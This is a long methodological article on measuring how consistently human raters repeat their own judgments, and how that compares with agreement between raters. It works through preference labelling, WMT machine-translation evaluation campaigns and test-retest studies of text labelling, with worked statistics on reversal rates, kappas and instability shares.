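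*Robots in the City* (2026) reports repeats with the images in the same positions and with the positions swapped, although its raters were two AI models rather than people. The models chose between images of streets with different robots or none. They repeated their choice in 81% and 82% of trials when the positions stayed the same, and in 74% and 75% when the positions were swapped.

The difference gives the strength of the lean. Treat the rater who sees A on the left and the same rater who sees it on the right as two people, and the equation for two raters applies:

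reversal rate when swapped = reversal rate in the same order + (p_left − p_right)²

Here p_left and p_right are the rater's chances of picking A in each position. A gap of seven percentage points means that moving a response to the other side typically changed its chance of being picked by about 26 percentage points (√0.07 ≈ 0.26). Position may affect human raters much less than this, but a team can only find out by testing both orders.

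Swapping the order within the pair on a random half of the repeats is better than swapping it on all of them. When a team shuffles the order separately for each rater, two raters see a pair in the same order about half the time. Self-agreement should be measured on the same mixture of orders, or it won't give the right floor. Swapping every repeat makes any lean toward the first or second position count too heavily against the raters, while swapping none means the lean isn't counted at all.

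Before comparing labels, the team must convert "left" and "right" back into the responses they stood for. Somani (2026) did this in *PriorProof*, a study where mathematicians judged which of two proofs took the less standard route.

### Counting ties and changes of strength

If raters must choose A or B, a repeated item gets either the same label or the reverse. If they can also mark ties or strength of preference, as on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, a reversal can be defined in several ways, and the reversal rate can differ widely between definitions.

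| First and second labels | Repeats |
|---|---|
| Same response, same strength | 45 |
| Tie both times | 10 |
| Same response, different strength | 15 |
| Tie once, a preference once | 18 |
| Opposite responses | 12 |

Self-agreement is 55% if the labels have to be identical and 70% if a change of strength doesn't matter. Only 12 of the 100 repeats are reversals. If the team leaves out every repeat that includes a tie, 72 repeats remain and the reversal rate rises from 12% to 17%.

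Changes of strength matter least if the team will reduce its labels to "chosen" and "rejected". A move into or out of a tie matters if the team drops ties, because one label would keep the pair in the dataset and the other would remove it. Publishing the whole table lets readers apply their own rule. The team has to use the same rule for self-agreement and cross-rater agreement, or the instability share will compare figures calculated under different rules.

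### How many repeats

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the textbook formula in small samples, shows how precise this is. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of repeats and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 51 out of 75 choices repeat, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate is about 57% to 77%. Plans based on this figure should therefore allow for about 23% to 43% of choices failing to repeat.

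To get within five points either way, a team needs roughly n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05² repeats.

| Expected self-agreement | Repeats needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 68% | 335 |
| 75% | 289 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 90% | 139 |

The time needed for repeats depends on the task. Lv and colleagues allow ten to fifteen minutes per pair for long research reports, so 335 repeats would take 56 to 84 hours. Short chatbot answers would take far less time.

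A rough estimate of the reversal rate is often enough. With 100 repeats, an observed rate of 5% has a confidence interval from 2% to 11%, and a rate of 25% has one from 18% to 34%. That is precise enough to distinguish a team whose raters rarely reverse their labels from one whose agreement is close to the limit set by reversals, but estimating the instability share takes more repeats.

These calculations treat every repeat as independent, but the 75 repeats came from only ten people, and some raters are more consistent than others. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per rater and ρ measures how alike one rater's repeats are. If ρ were 0.1, meaning raters' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, the 75 repeats would give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval would widen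 to 53–80%.

This correction matters for claims about raters in general. With eight raters and the same ρ, no number of repeats would give more information than 80 independent ones, so only recruiting more raters would help beyond that point. A team that only wants to know about its own eight raters doesn't need the correction, because all of them are in the sample.

Judging an individual rater takes far more repeats than most checks contain. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) had planned to screen participants with six repeated ratings each, but dropped the plan because strict filtering would have excluded too many attentive people. A rater who repeats her answer 80% of the time has only a 26% chance of doing so on all six. *InterSocialBench* (2026) included one repeat in each form of 40 scenarios, and sensibly treated a failed repeat as a reason to look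 closer, without excluding anyone for it.

Consistency scores also need to be reported alongside the score expected by chance. Each of Somani's four mathematicians judged 100 comparisons, which included 12 pairs shown three times each. Three of the mathematicians agreed with their own majority choice in 33 to 35 of those 36 viewings, and the fourth did so in 28 (78%). Coin tosses would average 27, because at least two of every three tosses match. Somani left the fourth mathematician out of the main results.

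### A worked example from 2026

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, built repeats into their study. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI responses to the same question were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three annotators rated each of the 90 main pairs, and each annotator saw 33 or 34 of them, plus three repeats, two "catch" pairs with the same response on both sides, and three pairs that tested whether similar formatting inflated the ratings.

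The researchers repeated pairs from the annotator's own set, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between. They chose repeats that covered at least three levels of similarity and always used ordinary pairs for the first and last items. Annotators rated overall similarity in one round, then meaning and form separately a day later.

| Rating | Same score on repeat | Average change | Two annotators within one point | Krippendorff's alpha between annotators |
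|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.33 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 | 81.5% | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 0.606 |

No rating changed by more than one point when the item was repeated. Raters gave the catch pairs the top score in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two, so inattention is unlikely to explain the changes.

The figures also give an upper limit for the instability share, which for ratings is the average squared change when a rater repeats an item, divided by the average squared difference between raters. For overall similarity, eight of the 24 repeats changed by one point, so the numerator is 0.33. Two annotators differed by at least two points in 21.9% of comparisons, so the denominator is at least 4 × 0.219 = 0.88. The share is therefore at most 38%, and most of the disagreement came from differences between annotators.

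With only 24 repeats, this estimate is imprecise. The true rate of change could be anywhere from 18% to 53%, and at 53% the limit on the share would rise to about 61%. Some annotators may also have remembered their scores, because the repeats came quickly. Both rounds together took about an hour, so 12 items took less than ten minutes.

A team collecting preference labels could copy most of this design but should wait longer before repeating an item. Swapping the order of the two responses on the repeat would also test more than it did here, because order doesn't affect how similar two responses are. With preference labels, a tendency to favor the left-hand response would show up as a reversal.

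### Looking for cycles instead

A team can also check a rater's consistency without a second session by using comparisons among three responses to the same prompt. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C but then prefers C to A, her choices form a cycle, and no consistent ranking can explain them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes measuring how often a rater avoids such cycles. If raters already compare all three pairs, the check needs no extra labels.

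The measure is weak for forced choices. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and six have no cycle, so a person choosing at random passes 75% of the time. With ties allowed, 13 of 27 outcomes pass, or 48%. According to the paper, the measure is unsuitable when raters can't call a tie.

Checking for cycles, where a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, misses many reversals. If A and B are almost equally good and C is clearly worse than both, a rater may switch between A and B every time she sees them without ever producing a cycle. The check can also miss drift, because a rater may rank all three responses one way in March and the opposite way in June, with no cycle either time. A rater can also produce a cycle without wavering if she has a broad criterion such as "overall quality" and consistently judges one pair on accuracy and another on style.

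*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* reports a related check on the evaluators who had separate sets. The researchers derived a ranking from each evaluator's choices and found that 83% to 89% of those choices fitted it. But each set had 170 comparisons among 130 texts, so a text appeared fewer than three times on average, and a ranking built from so few choices will fit them well even if they are random. The researchers therefore calculated the fit expected from random choices, and the evaluators' fit was significantly better in 34 of 45 conditions. Neither method gives a reversal rate a team could use as a floor.

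### How a faulty check shows in the data

Most faults leave traces if the team keeps the time of each label, the positions of the responses and both answers.

| Problem | Signs in the data |
|---|---|
| Raters remember their answers | Fewer reversals at short intervals; repeats take much less time than first viewings |
| Raters' standards drift | Reversals mostly go one way; cross-rater agreement changes between sessions |
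| The guidelines changed between sessions | Reversals gather on pairs that the new rule covers |
| Raters favour one side | More reversals when the order is swapped |
| Nobody converted left and right back into responses | Almost every swapped repeat looks like a reversal, even on obvious pairs |
| Raters are careless | Reversals near 50% on obvious pairs; failures on catch pairs |
| Raters recognise the check | Repeats take longer than new pairs of similar length |
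| The sample isn't random | The repeated pairs had more or less first-round disagreement than the rest |
| Unsteady raters dropped out | Those who left had agreed less with their colleagues in the first round |

The direction of the reversals gives a simple test for drift. A rater whose choice probability stays the same is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A. In a random sample, reversals towards the shorter response should therefore be about as common as reversals towards the longer one, even if the rater strongly prefers short answers. If 30 of 40 reversals go towards the shorter response, the rater has probably come to value brevity more, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The team can repeat the test for any other feature it suspects, such as a more cautious tone, but the more features it tests, the more likely one is to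 look uneven by chance.

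## Self-agreement in machine translation evaluation

Machine translation has the longest record of self-agreement measurements. Each year since 2006, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT, now a conference) has asked research groups to translate the same texts with their systems, and people have judged the results. The organisers use these judgments to rank the systems and to test automatic scoring methods, so they have had a strong reason to check the judges' reliability. In the years when judges ranked translations, the organisers repeated some items and reported self-agreement alongside cross-rater agreement.

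The task in those years was close to preference labelling. A judge saw a sentence, a human reference translation and five machine translations in random order, and ranked the five from best to worst. Judges could declare ties but received little other instruction. The organisers then turned each ranking into ten pairwise choices, one for each pair. These ten choices carry less information than ten separate comparisons would. If a judge moves one translation from first place to last on the second viewing and keeps the other four in order, four of the ten choices reverse.

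WMT no longer uses this method. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes. The first two campaigns used separate scores for meaning and fluency, and ranking took over in 2008. In 2017 the organisers replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a judge scores each translation from 0 to 100, and in 2022 they added descriptions of what the scores mean. WMT has since adopted the method proposed in that paper, in which annotators mark the errors before they give a score. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators marked errors in two translations side by side, and in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators revised existing marks.

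### Three tasks in 2008

*Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports raw agreement rates, so the instability share can be calculated without any assumption about chance. More than 100 people took part. Each judge saw 10% of the items twice, and 40% of the items came from a pool that all judges shared.

Judges ranked translations of whole sentences, ranked translations of a short phrase within a sentence, and decided whether the translation of a phrase was acceptable.

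| Task | Agreement between judges | Self-agreement | Instability share | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sentences | 57.8% | 69.1% | 73% | 18 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | 67.1% | 82.5% | 53% | 10 seconds |
| Accepting or rejecting phrases | 82.1% | 92.8% | 40% | 8.5 seconds |

On whole sentences, judges changed 31% of their pairwise choices when they saw the same item again. Some of these changes were to or from a tie, so the reversal rate was lower. If all the judges had shared the same views but been just as inconsistent, they would have agreed on about 69% of comparisons, and most of the disagreement between them would have remained.

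In the yes-or-no task, by contrast, judges contradicted themselves on only 7% of phrases but each other on 18%, so 60% of their disagreement came from different ideas of what is acceptable. A rule about acceptable translations could have resolved a larger share of the disagreement here than in sentence ranking. A team that looks only at cross-rater agreement would be tempted to revise the guidelines for sentence ranking instead, because agreement was much lower there.

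Callison-Burch and colleagues wondered whether ranking sentences was too complex, because a translation can be better in one way and worse in another, but they didn't recommend dropping it. The way they selected phrases may have favoured easy ones, and the system rankings from the phrase tasks had an average correlation of only 0.51 with those from whole sentences.

### Chance agreement and reference translations

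*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) used the 2010 data to test two details of the WMT method that could have distorted these figures.

The organisers set chance agreement at one third by assuming that a judge choosing at random would prefer A, prefer B and declare a tie equally often. Judges actually declared ties in only 16.8% of comparisons, which raises chance agreement to 37.4% and lowers both kappas.

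The other is the human reference translation. In 2010 the organisers included it among the five candidates to catch people who clicked at random. This raised agreement, because judges could easily agree that the reference was the best.

| 2010 data | Cross-rater kappa | Self-agreement kappa | Instability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| References included, chance one third | 0.487 | 0.633 | 72% |
| References included, chance 37.4% | 0.454 | 0.609 | 72% |
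| References excluded, chance one third | 0.439 | 0.601 | 71% |
| References excluded, chance 37.4% | 0.403 | 0.575 | 71% |

The kappas change by as much as 0.08, but the share hardly changes. The change in chance agreement cancels out of the share, and the references, which could have affected it, happened to raise both kinds of agreement in about the same proportion. The one-third figure implies that judges agreed with themselves on about 75.5% of comparisons and with each other on 65.8%, compared with about 73% and 63% without the references.

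Raters agreed less on longer sentences. Once Bojar and colleagues removed the references, agreement between raters was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had twenty. They suggested showing raters fewer translations at a time or splitting long sentences.

### Four years of kappas

*Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports both kappas for four campaigns. The table shows their averages over the language pairs and the instability share calculated from them.

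| Year | Cross-rater kappa | Self-agreement kappa | Instability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.395 | 0.583 | 69% |
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 | 89% |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 | 70% |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 | 76% |

The shares depend on the assumption that chance agreement was the same for the repeated items as for the items that several judges saw. This is probably close to true, since the judges and the task were the same, but the tie rate could have differed. If judges declared ties on 17% of the shared comparisons and 12% of the repeated ones, chance agreement would be 37% and 40% respectively, and the share for 2014 would be 72% instead of 76%. Most of the disagreement would still have come from judges who couldn't repeat their own choices.

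Between 2011 and 2012, the cross-rater kappa fell by 0.07 and the self-agreement kappa fell by 0.18. The organisers stopped including reference translations in 2012, and Bojar and colleagues suspect that the references had inflated agreement in 2011. This change explains the fall in cross-rater agreement better than the fall in self-agreement, because removing the references from the 2010 data lowered the cross-rater kappa by about 0.05 and the self-agreement kappa by only about 0.03. Either the judges were much less consistent in 2012 or the repeated items gave a poor estimate of self-agreement.

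The estimates may be unreliable, because the results vary widely between language pairs. In 2014 the share was 55% for translation from Russian into English and 89% from Czech into English, although the instructions were identical. For German into English it was 104%, because the judges agreed with themselves less (0.344) than with each other (0.368). This should not happen if judges' inconsistency sets a minimum on how much they disagree with each other.

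The floor may not apply here, because the two figures don't cover the same comparisons. WMT measured cross-rater agreement on every comparison that two or more judges had made, but self-agreement only on comparisons that one judge had made more than once. If a few inconsistent judges made most of the repeats, they could pull self-agreement below the average agreement of the whole group. This is a realistic worry for English–German in 2013, when only 12 of the 38 researchers judged any sentence twice, and those 12 had from 3 to 240 repeats each.

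Chance could also explain the result. Each repeated ranking supplies ten linked choices, so there are far fewer independent repeats than choices. The German–English self-agreement kappa had been 0.535 a year earlier, and 0.643 among researchers. The fall to 0.344 looks more like the effect of a small sample than a change in how people judge translations from German.

### Researchers and crowd workers

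In 2013 about two thirds of the judgments came from paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The rest came from the researchers who had entered systems in the competition. Averaged over eight language pairs, the researchers had a cross-rater kappa of 0.40 and a self-agreement kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.25 and 0.46 for the crowd workers.

Researchers disagreed less than crowd workers, both with themselves and with each other. Because both kinds of disagreement were lower in about equal proportion, the instability share was almost the same, at 74% for researchers and 71% for crowd workers. The share alone does not show how much lower the crowd workers' ceiling was. Even if all the crowd workers had shared the same views, their kappa would have reached only about 0.46, not far above what the researchers achieved despite their differences.

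The averages also include one group with very low agreement. Crowd workers who judged translations from English into Czech had a cross-rater kappa of 0.075 and a self-agreement kappa of 0.242. The researchers' kappas on the same language pair were 0.408 and 0.547, so the translations can't have been impossible to rank. Someone who saw only the crowd workers' results might have blamed the translations for the low agreement.

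Researchers and crowd workers also seem to have had different standards. In five of the eight language pairs, the cross-rater kappa for everyone together was lower than the kappa within either group. For Czech into English, it was 0.342 among researchers, 0.279 among crowd workers and 0.244 overall. The overall figure includes comparisons between researchers and crowd workers, who must have disagreed with each other more often than with members of their own group. Mixing the two groups therefore explains part of the low average for 2013.

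In 2014 the organisers used only researchers and trusted volunteers as judges. Agreement rose because the crowd workers were gone, but the remaining judges hadn't become more consistent. On the same eight language pairs, the average kappa was 0.36 between raters and 0.51 for self-agreement, slightly below the researchers' figures from the year before.

### A rerun with translation students

In *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, Vela and van Genabith (2015) repeated the English–German part of the 2013 campaign with translation students. They kept the original instructions and again showed raters five translations at a time with a reference.

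In a pilot study, 25 students and a lecturer all received the same 200 items, 20 of which were repeats. In the main study, 37 students each received a different set of 200 items, again with 20 repeats, and 20 items appeared in every set. Only 14 of the 26 people in the pilot and 19 of the 37 in the main study ranked all 200 items.

| English–German judges | Cross-rater kappa | Self-agreement kappa | Instability share |
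|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2013 | 0.239 | 0.452 | 72% |
| Researchers, 2013 | 0.457 | 0.649 | 65% |
| Translation students, pilot | 0.494 | 0.745 | 50% |
| Translation students, main study | 0.510 | 0.772 | 47% |

At face value, the students agreed with themselves much more often than the researchers did, but with each other only slightly more often. They also declared fewer ties. Many complained that the translations were too similar in quality to rank easily, and said they had to put the errors in order before ranking the sentences. Vela and van Genabith take this as a sign that the students worked more thoroughly.

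The students' kappas are too high, though, because the chance agreement used to calculate them is too low. With three possible outcomes, chance agreement can't be lower than one third, because the squares of three proportions that add up to 1 must add up to at least one third. The paper lists lower values for 10 of the 17 people whose self-agreement it measured in the pilot, including one of 9.5%, so the proportions behind those values can't have added up to 1.

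The raw rates allow a partial correction. On average, the pilot group repeated 79.9% of their pairwise choices. If chance agreement is at least one third, their average kappa can be at most (0.799 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.70. That is still above the researchers' 0.649, but the gap is half as large as it first appeared. The researchers' figure also comes from only 12 people. With a self-agreement kappa of 0.70, the pilot's instability share would be about 60%, but the cross-rater kappa may have the same error, and correcting it would bring the share back down.

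Individual students differed a lot. One repeated 52% of her choices and three repeated all of them, although students who ranked only a few items may have had very few choices to repeat.

Even with the correction, self-agreement on one language pair ranged from 0.45 for crowd workers to about 0.70 for students, although everyone had the same brief instructions. The limit on agreement therefore depended considerably on who the raters were. A team whose raters are inconsistent should consider whether it has the right raters as well as the right guidelines.

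### Repeats after the switch to scores

The move to scores from 0 to 100 made self-agreement harder to track. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, note that the organisers considered kappa unsuitable for such a scale and sometimes treated quality control as if it measured agreement. In 2018 the campaign still included repeated items, but used them as a test that annotators had to pass by giving similar scores. By 2020, the quality checks for translations out of English used only sentences that the organisers had deliberately damaged.

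In 2022 the organisers gave every annotator in six language pairs a shared set of 100 segments (usually single sentences), in the same order and with the same context. This works well for comparing annotators with each other. Some of the excerpts overlapped, which accidentally repeated a few segments, and Knowles and Lo used these repeats to study self-agreement.

For most annotators, the median difference between two scores for the same segment was five points or less, but for some it was as high as 29. Each annotator had only five to seven repeats, so Knowles and Lo warn against concluding much from these results.

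The small differences are also weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. One annotator used only five scores for the whole set, from 83 to 87, so their repeat scores could never differ by more than four points, however carelessly they were chosen. Other annotators kept close to the marks on the slider. Their median difference could also be low, but when they moved a score by one or two marks, it changed by about 17 or 33 points. A difference in points can only be interpreted relative to the spread of scores that the annotator uses.

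The median correlation between two annotators' scores ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order of the translations and 0 means none. Some pairs of annotators had correlations around zero. The organisers could have found out how much of this disagreement came from individual annotators being inconsistent by having them score the same set again a week or two later.

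Such a repeat would have to show each segment in the same context, because otherwise an effect of the context would look like instability. Knowles and Lo found that annotators gave slightly lower scores to a translation if they had meanwhile seen it among damaged sentences from the same document.

### A retest after two months

Kocmi and colleagues ran a proper retest as part of their 2024 study, which compared Error Span Annotation (ESA) with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an older and more expensive method. In both, annotators mark each error as minor or major. ESA annotators then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. MQM annotators, who need special training, also classify every error by type, and a formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error.

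The material came from the 2023 WMT campaign and consisted of 207 English segments in 13 German versions, one of them by a human translator. Two months after the first round, the same annotators went through the same documents again in the same order.

| Measure | ESA, same annotator | ESA, different annotators | MQM, same annotator | MQM, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.149 | 0.254 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
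| Pearson correlation | 0.403 | 0.482 | 0.189 | 0.281 |
| Any error found again | 69.6% | 66.6% | 61.9% | 40.1% |
| Minor error found again | 70.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 44.4% |
| Major error found again | 82.6% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 62.9% |

Kendall's tau-c measures whether two sets of scores put the translations in the same order, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The last three rows give the share of segments with an error marked in one set of annotations that also have an error marked in the other.

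Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better than MQM on all these measures, but their table has one exception. Self-agreement measured by Kendall's tau-c was higher for MQM annotators (0.207) than for ESA annotators (0.149), while the Pearson correlation was more than twice as high for ESA. The results may differ because most MQM scores lie close to zero, with a long tail of bad translations, and a few changes in that tail can affect the Pearson correlation a lot. Whatever the reason, the retest doesn't establish that ESA makes individual annotators more consistent.

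Four of the self-agreement figures are also lower than the matching figures for different annotators. The columns compare different things, so this does not show that annotators agree more with each other than with themselves.

For ESA, the figures for different annotators compare eight bilingual speakers with ten translators from another company, who marked more than twice as many errors. Nobody measured the translators' self-agreement, but if it was higher than the bilingual speakers', the agreement between the two groups could also exceed the bilingual speakers' self-agreement. Assuming that the bilingual speakers took the retest, their self-correlation was 0.403. By Spearman's correction for attenuation, the correlation of 0.482 between the groups would then require a self-correlation of at least 0.482² / 0.403, or about 0.58, from the translators, which is possible.

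For MQM, the comparison is even less direct. Kocmi and colleagues compared their own annotators with those of the official WMT campaign, who used a different interface and saw the translations in a different order. The official annotators marked an average of 3.4 errors per segment, against 0.5 in the new study. With almost seven times as many marks in the official data, any given error was much more likely to overlap with one of them. This also explains why the marked passages overlapped more often between the two campaigns (50%) than when MQM annotators repeated their own work (29%).

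Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report the same pattern with another measure, Spearman's rank correlation. For ordinary ESA scores, the correlation was 0.222 for the same annotator and 0.376 for different annotators. The annotations are almost certainly the same as in the other study, because the average score and number of errors match exactly, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

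In their new experiment, an AI system marked likely errors before the annotator started. The correlation rose to 0.486 for the same annotator after two months and 0.533 for different annotators. Only about 30% of the annotators did the work again, so here too the two figures come from different groups. The AI marks can also make annotators look more consistent than their own judgment is, because everyone starts from the same suggestions both times. When the researchers calculated scores from the marked errors alone, both correlations rose to almost 0.7, and much of that agreement came from the AI system.

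### Repeats within one campaign in 2026

Annotators appear far more consistent in the newest figures. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score Japanese translations of English texts from the 2025 WMT campaign. The researchers included duplicates of some translations and measured the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

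With ordinary ESA, an annotator's two scores differed by 5.9 points on average, and two annotators' scores differed by 15.9. With clearer instructions, a tutorial and a scale in steps of five points, the differences were 5.5 and 13.4. The same floor applies to average differences in points as to disagreement rates, so dividing the first difference by the second gives an instability share of 37% for ordinary ESA and 41% for the revised version. Squaring the differences first, as in the earlier calculation for ratings, would put more weight on large gaps. It would give shares of about 14% and 17% if the two kinds of difference had similarly shaped distributions.

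A larger campaign, with other annotators and more translation systems, gave less consistent results. Depending on how many translations appeared on the screen at once, annotators differed from themselves by 8.4 to 14.1 points and from each other by 17 to 20. Measured in points, their differences from themselves were therefore 44% to 74% as large as their differences from each other. Showing three translations together instead of one reduced the difference between annotators from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but their differences from themselves didn't shrink (9.7 and 10.5).

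All these repeats came within one campaign. Annotators saw every version of a document, including the duplicates, and could return to earlier screens to change their scores. An annotator who recognized a translation could look up her earlier score. The real instability share is therefore probably higher than 37%, perhaps by a lot.

The 2024 retest has the opposite problem, because annotators' standards could drift over two months. The studies also differ in language, annotators and measure, so the interval can't explain the whole gap between their results.

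## Test-retest studies of text labelling

Ranking five translations at once is demanding, which may explain some of the judges' inconsistency. Text labelling is usually easier, because a rater reads one short text and picks one of a few categories. Even so, the crowd workers in *Consistency is Key* changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks.

### Four tasks, two weeks apart

The researchers took 50 items from each of four English datasets. In the offence task, raters marked texts as offensive or not. In the sentiment task, they chose between positive, negative and objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression refers to anything, as "it" does in "it barked" but not in "it rained".

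The raters were native English speakers in the United States with a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform Prolific. They worked from each dataset's original instructions. The results cover the 16 people who labelled all 200 items twice.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement | Instability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
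| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

If the raters had all held the same views but been just as inconsistent, overall agreement would have risen by only 7.5 percentage points. The increase would have been largest for entailment, at 14 points.

All 16 raters were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 repeats each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points if all 16 were equally consistent.

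The raters' average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.04 with each other and 0.23 with themselves. These values imply that people who ignored the texts but assigned labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 65% of the time, so the overall agreement of 66.7% is hardly better than chance. The instability share is 80% when calculated from the kappas, close to the 77% from the raw rates.

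Much of this is because the researchers picked items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot, which removed most of the easy cases. Without clear examples of offensive and inoffensive texts, raters have few opportunities to agree beyond chance. Both disagreement rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a random sample from the same datasets.

The selection can also raise or lower the instability share, depending on the items. Suppose two other raters with the same choice probabilities as Marta and Joel labelled the invented dataset first, and the team kept only the pairs those two raters disagreed on. Marta and Joel's self-disagreement would rise from 24% to 33%, and their disagreement with each other from 34% to 54%. The share would fall from 71% to 60%, because contested pairs would make up more of the sample. If the most disputed items were mostly near-ties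 and settled differences mostly affected easier ones, the share would rise instead. The 77% describes these 200 difficult items and can't be applied to the full datasets.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had found almost the same rate in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability in Hate Speech Labelling*. *Consistency is Key* reports that self-agreement in that study was 74.5%, with raters from the same platform and a comparable interval. The 2023 study also compared labelling in English and German. The researchers expected less stable labels when a second language was involved, because people tend to find offensive phrases weaker in a second language, but didn't find this. The close match between 74.5% and 74.2% is probably partly luck, since raw self-agreement depends on the items and on how common each label is.

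### A grid for reading causes

The researchers ran the four-task experiment to test their proposal for inferring the causes of disagreement from the two kinds of agreement together. They sorted the items into the proposal's four combinations of agreement.

| Agreement between raters | Self-agreement | Intended meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Straightforward item | 40.0% |
| Low | High | Raters hold different views that may be equally valid | 14.5% |
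| Low | Low | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | 36.5% |
| High | Low | Systematic errors, or a change in people's values | 9.0% |

The last row has the fewest items, as the researchers expected. If both measures use the same cut-off between high and low, the minimum level of disagreement means that no item belongs in that row unless raters changed their views between rounds or didn't choose independently. But each item had only 16 repeats, so an item with a true self-agreement of 75% could easily score anywhere from 54% to 96%. Errors of that size would put some items in the last row by accident and misplace items in the other rows too.

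The researchers had also predicted that the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, would be more subjective than the two linguistic ones, so raters would disagree with each other on them but hold to their own views. But average self-agreement was lower on the social tasks (72%) than on the linguistic ones (77%). Entailment, supposedly an objective task, had the largest share of items in the "different views" row (20%), followed by offence (18%) and the other two tasks (10% each).

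To test the grid directly, two postdoctoral researchers in language processing read the instructions and items and marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They resolved disagreements by discussing them with a third colleague. If the grid were correct, the items they called ambiguous should have had lower self-agreement than those they called subjective, and the straightforward items should have scored high on both measures.

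Agreement rates didn't differ significantly between the three groups of items (p = 0.26). The experts also agreed little on the causes. Before discussion, their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora.

This failure doesn't prove that the grid is wrong. Two experts who can't agree on which items are ambiguous provide a poor standard for testing it, and 16 repeats per item are too few to place the items accurately. But nobody has shown that the grid identifies causes, and the researchers say they failed to validate it. The instability share doesn't depend on the grid, because calculating it requires no assumption about why raters are inconsistent.

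Different groups of raters can also have the same rates of agreement with themselves and with each other, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Suppose half of a large group always calls a text offensive, and the other half is undecided and calls it offensive on half of viewings. On average, raters agree with themselves 75% of the time and with each other about 62%. The rates are about the same in a group where 85% of raters call the text offensive on 85% of viewings and the rest do so on only 15%. The first group might need a rule that helps undecided raters, while the second has a minority that usually calls the text inoffensive. To tell the groups apart, a team would have to look at each rater's repeated labels, and one repeat per rater isn't enough.

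For someone deciding on new guidelines, a low self-agreement rate is therefore good evidence that labels are unstable but weak evidence that the instructions are unclear. Experts who read the disputed items may not identify the cause reliably either, since these two experts agreed so poorly.

### Different raters on the same task

Comparing raters who did the same task can help narrow down the cause. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, analysed more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European language datasets, which 83 native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. Annotators saw some tweets twice. The agreement measure was a version of Krippendorff's alpha that weights a disagreement between positive and negative four times as heavily as one involving neutral.

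One annotator labelled all the Croatian tweets and had a self-agreement of 0.78, based on more than 13,000 repeats. Another labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets and had a self-agreement of 0.24, based on about 40,000 repeats. These samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. The task was the same, and self-agreement was above 0.6 in most of the datasets, so Mozetič and colleagues concluded that the Spanish annotator's work was poor. That seems right, although harder tweets could also have lowered the Spanish annotator's self-agreement. A classifier trained on the Spanish labels performed barely better than chance.

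"Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification: The Role of Human Annotators" recommends excluding annotators with low self-agreement, and suggests minimums of 0.6 for self-agreement and 0.4 for agreement between annotators. These are rules of thumb from the paper's own datasets, and careful annotators could score below them on a harder task.

Two annotators labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76, but agreement between annotators was only 0.34, so the instability share is about 50%. If the two had shared a standard, agreement could have risen to about 0.68, so the case for discussing the guidelines is much stronger here than for the Spanish tweets.

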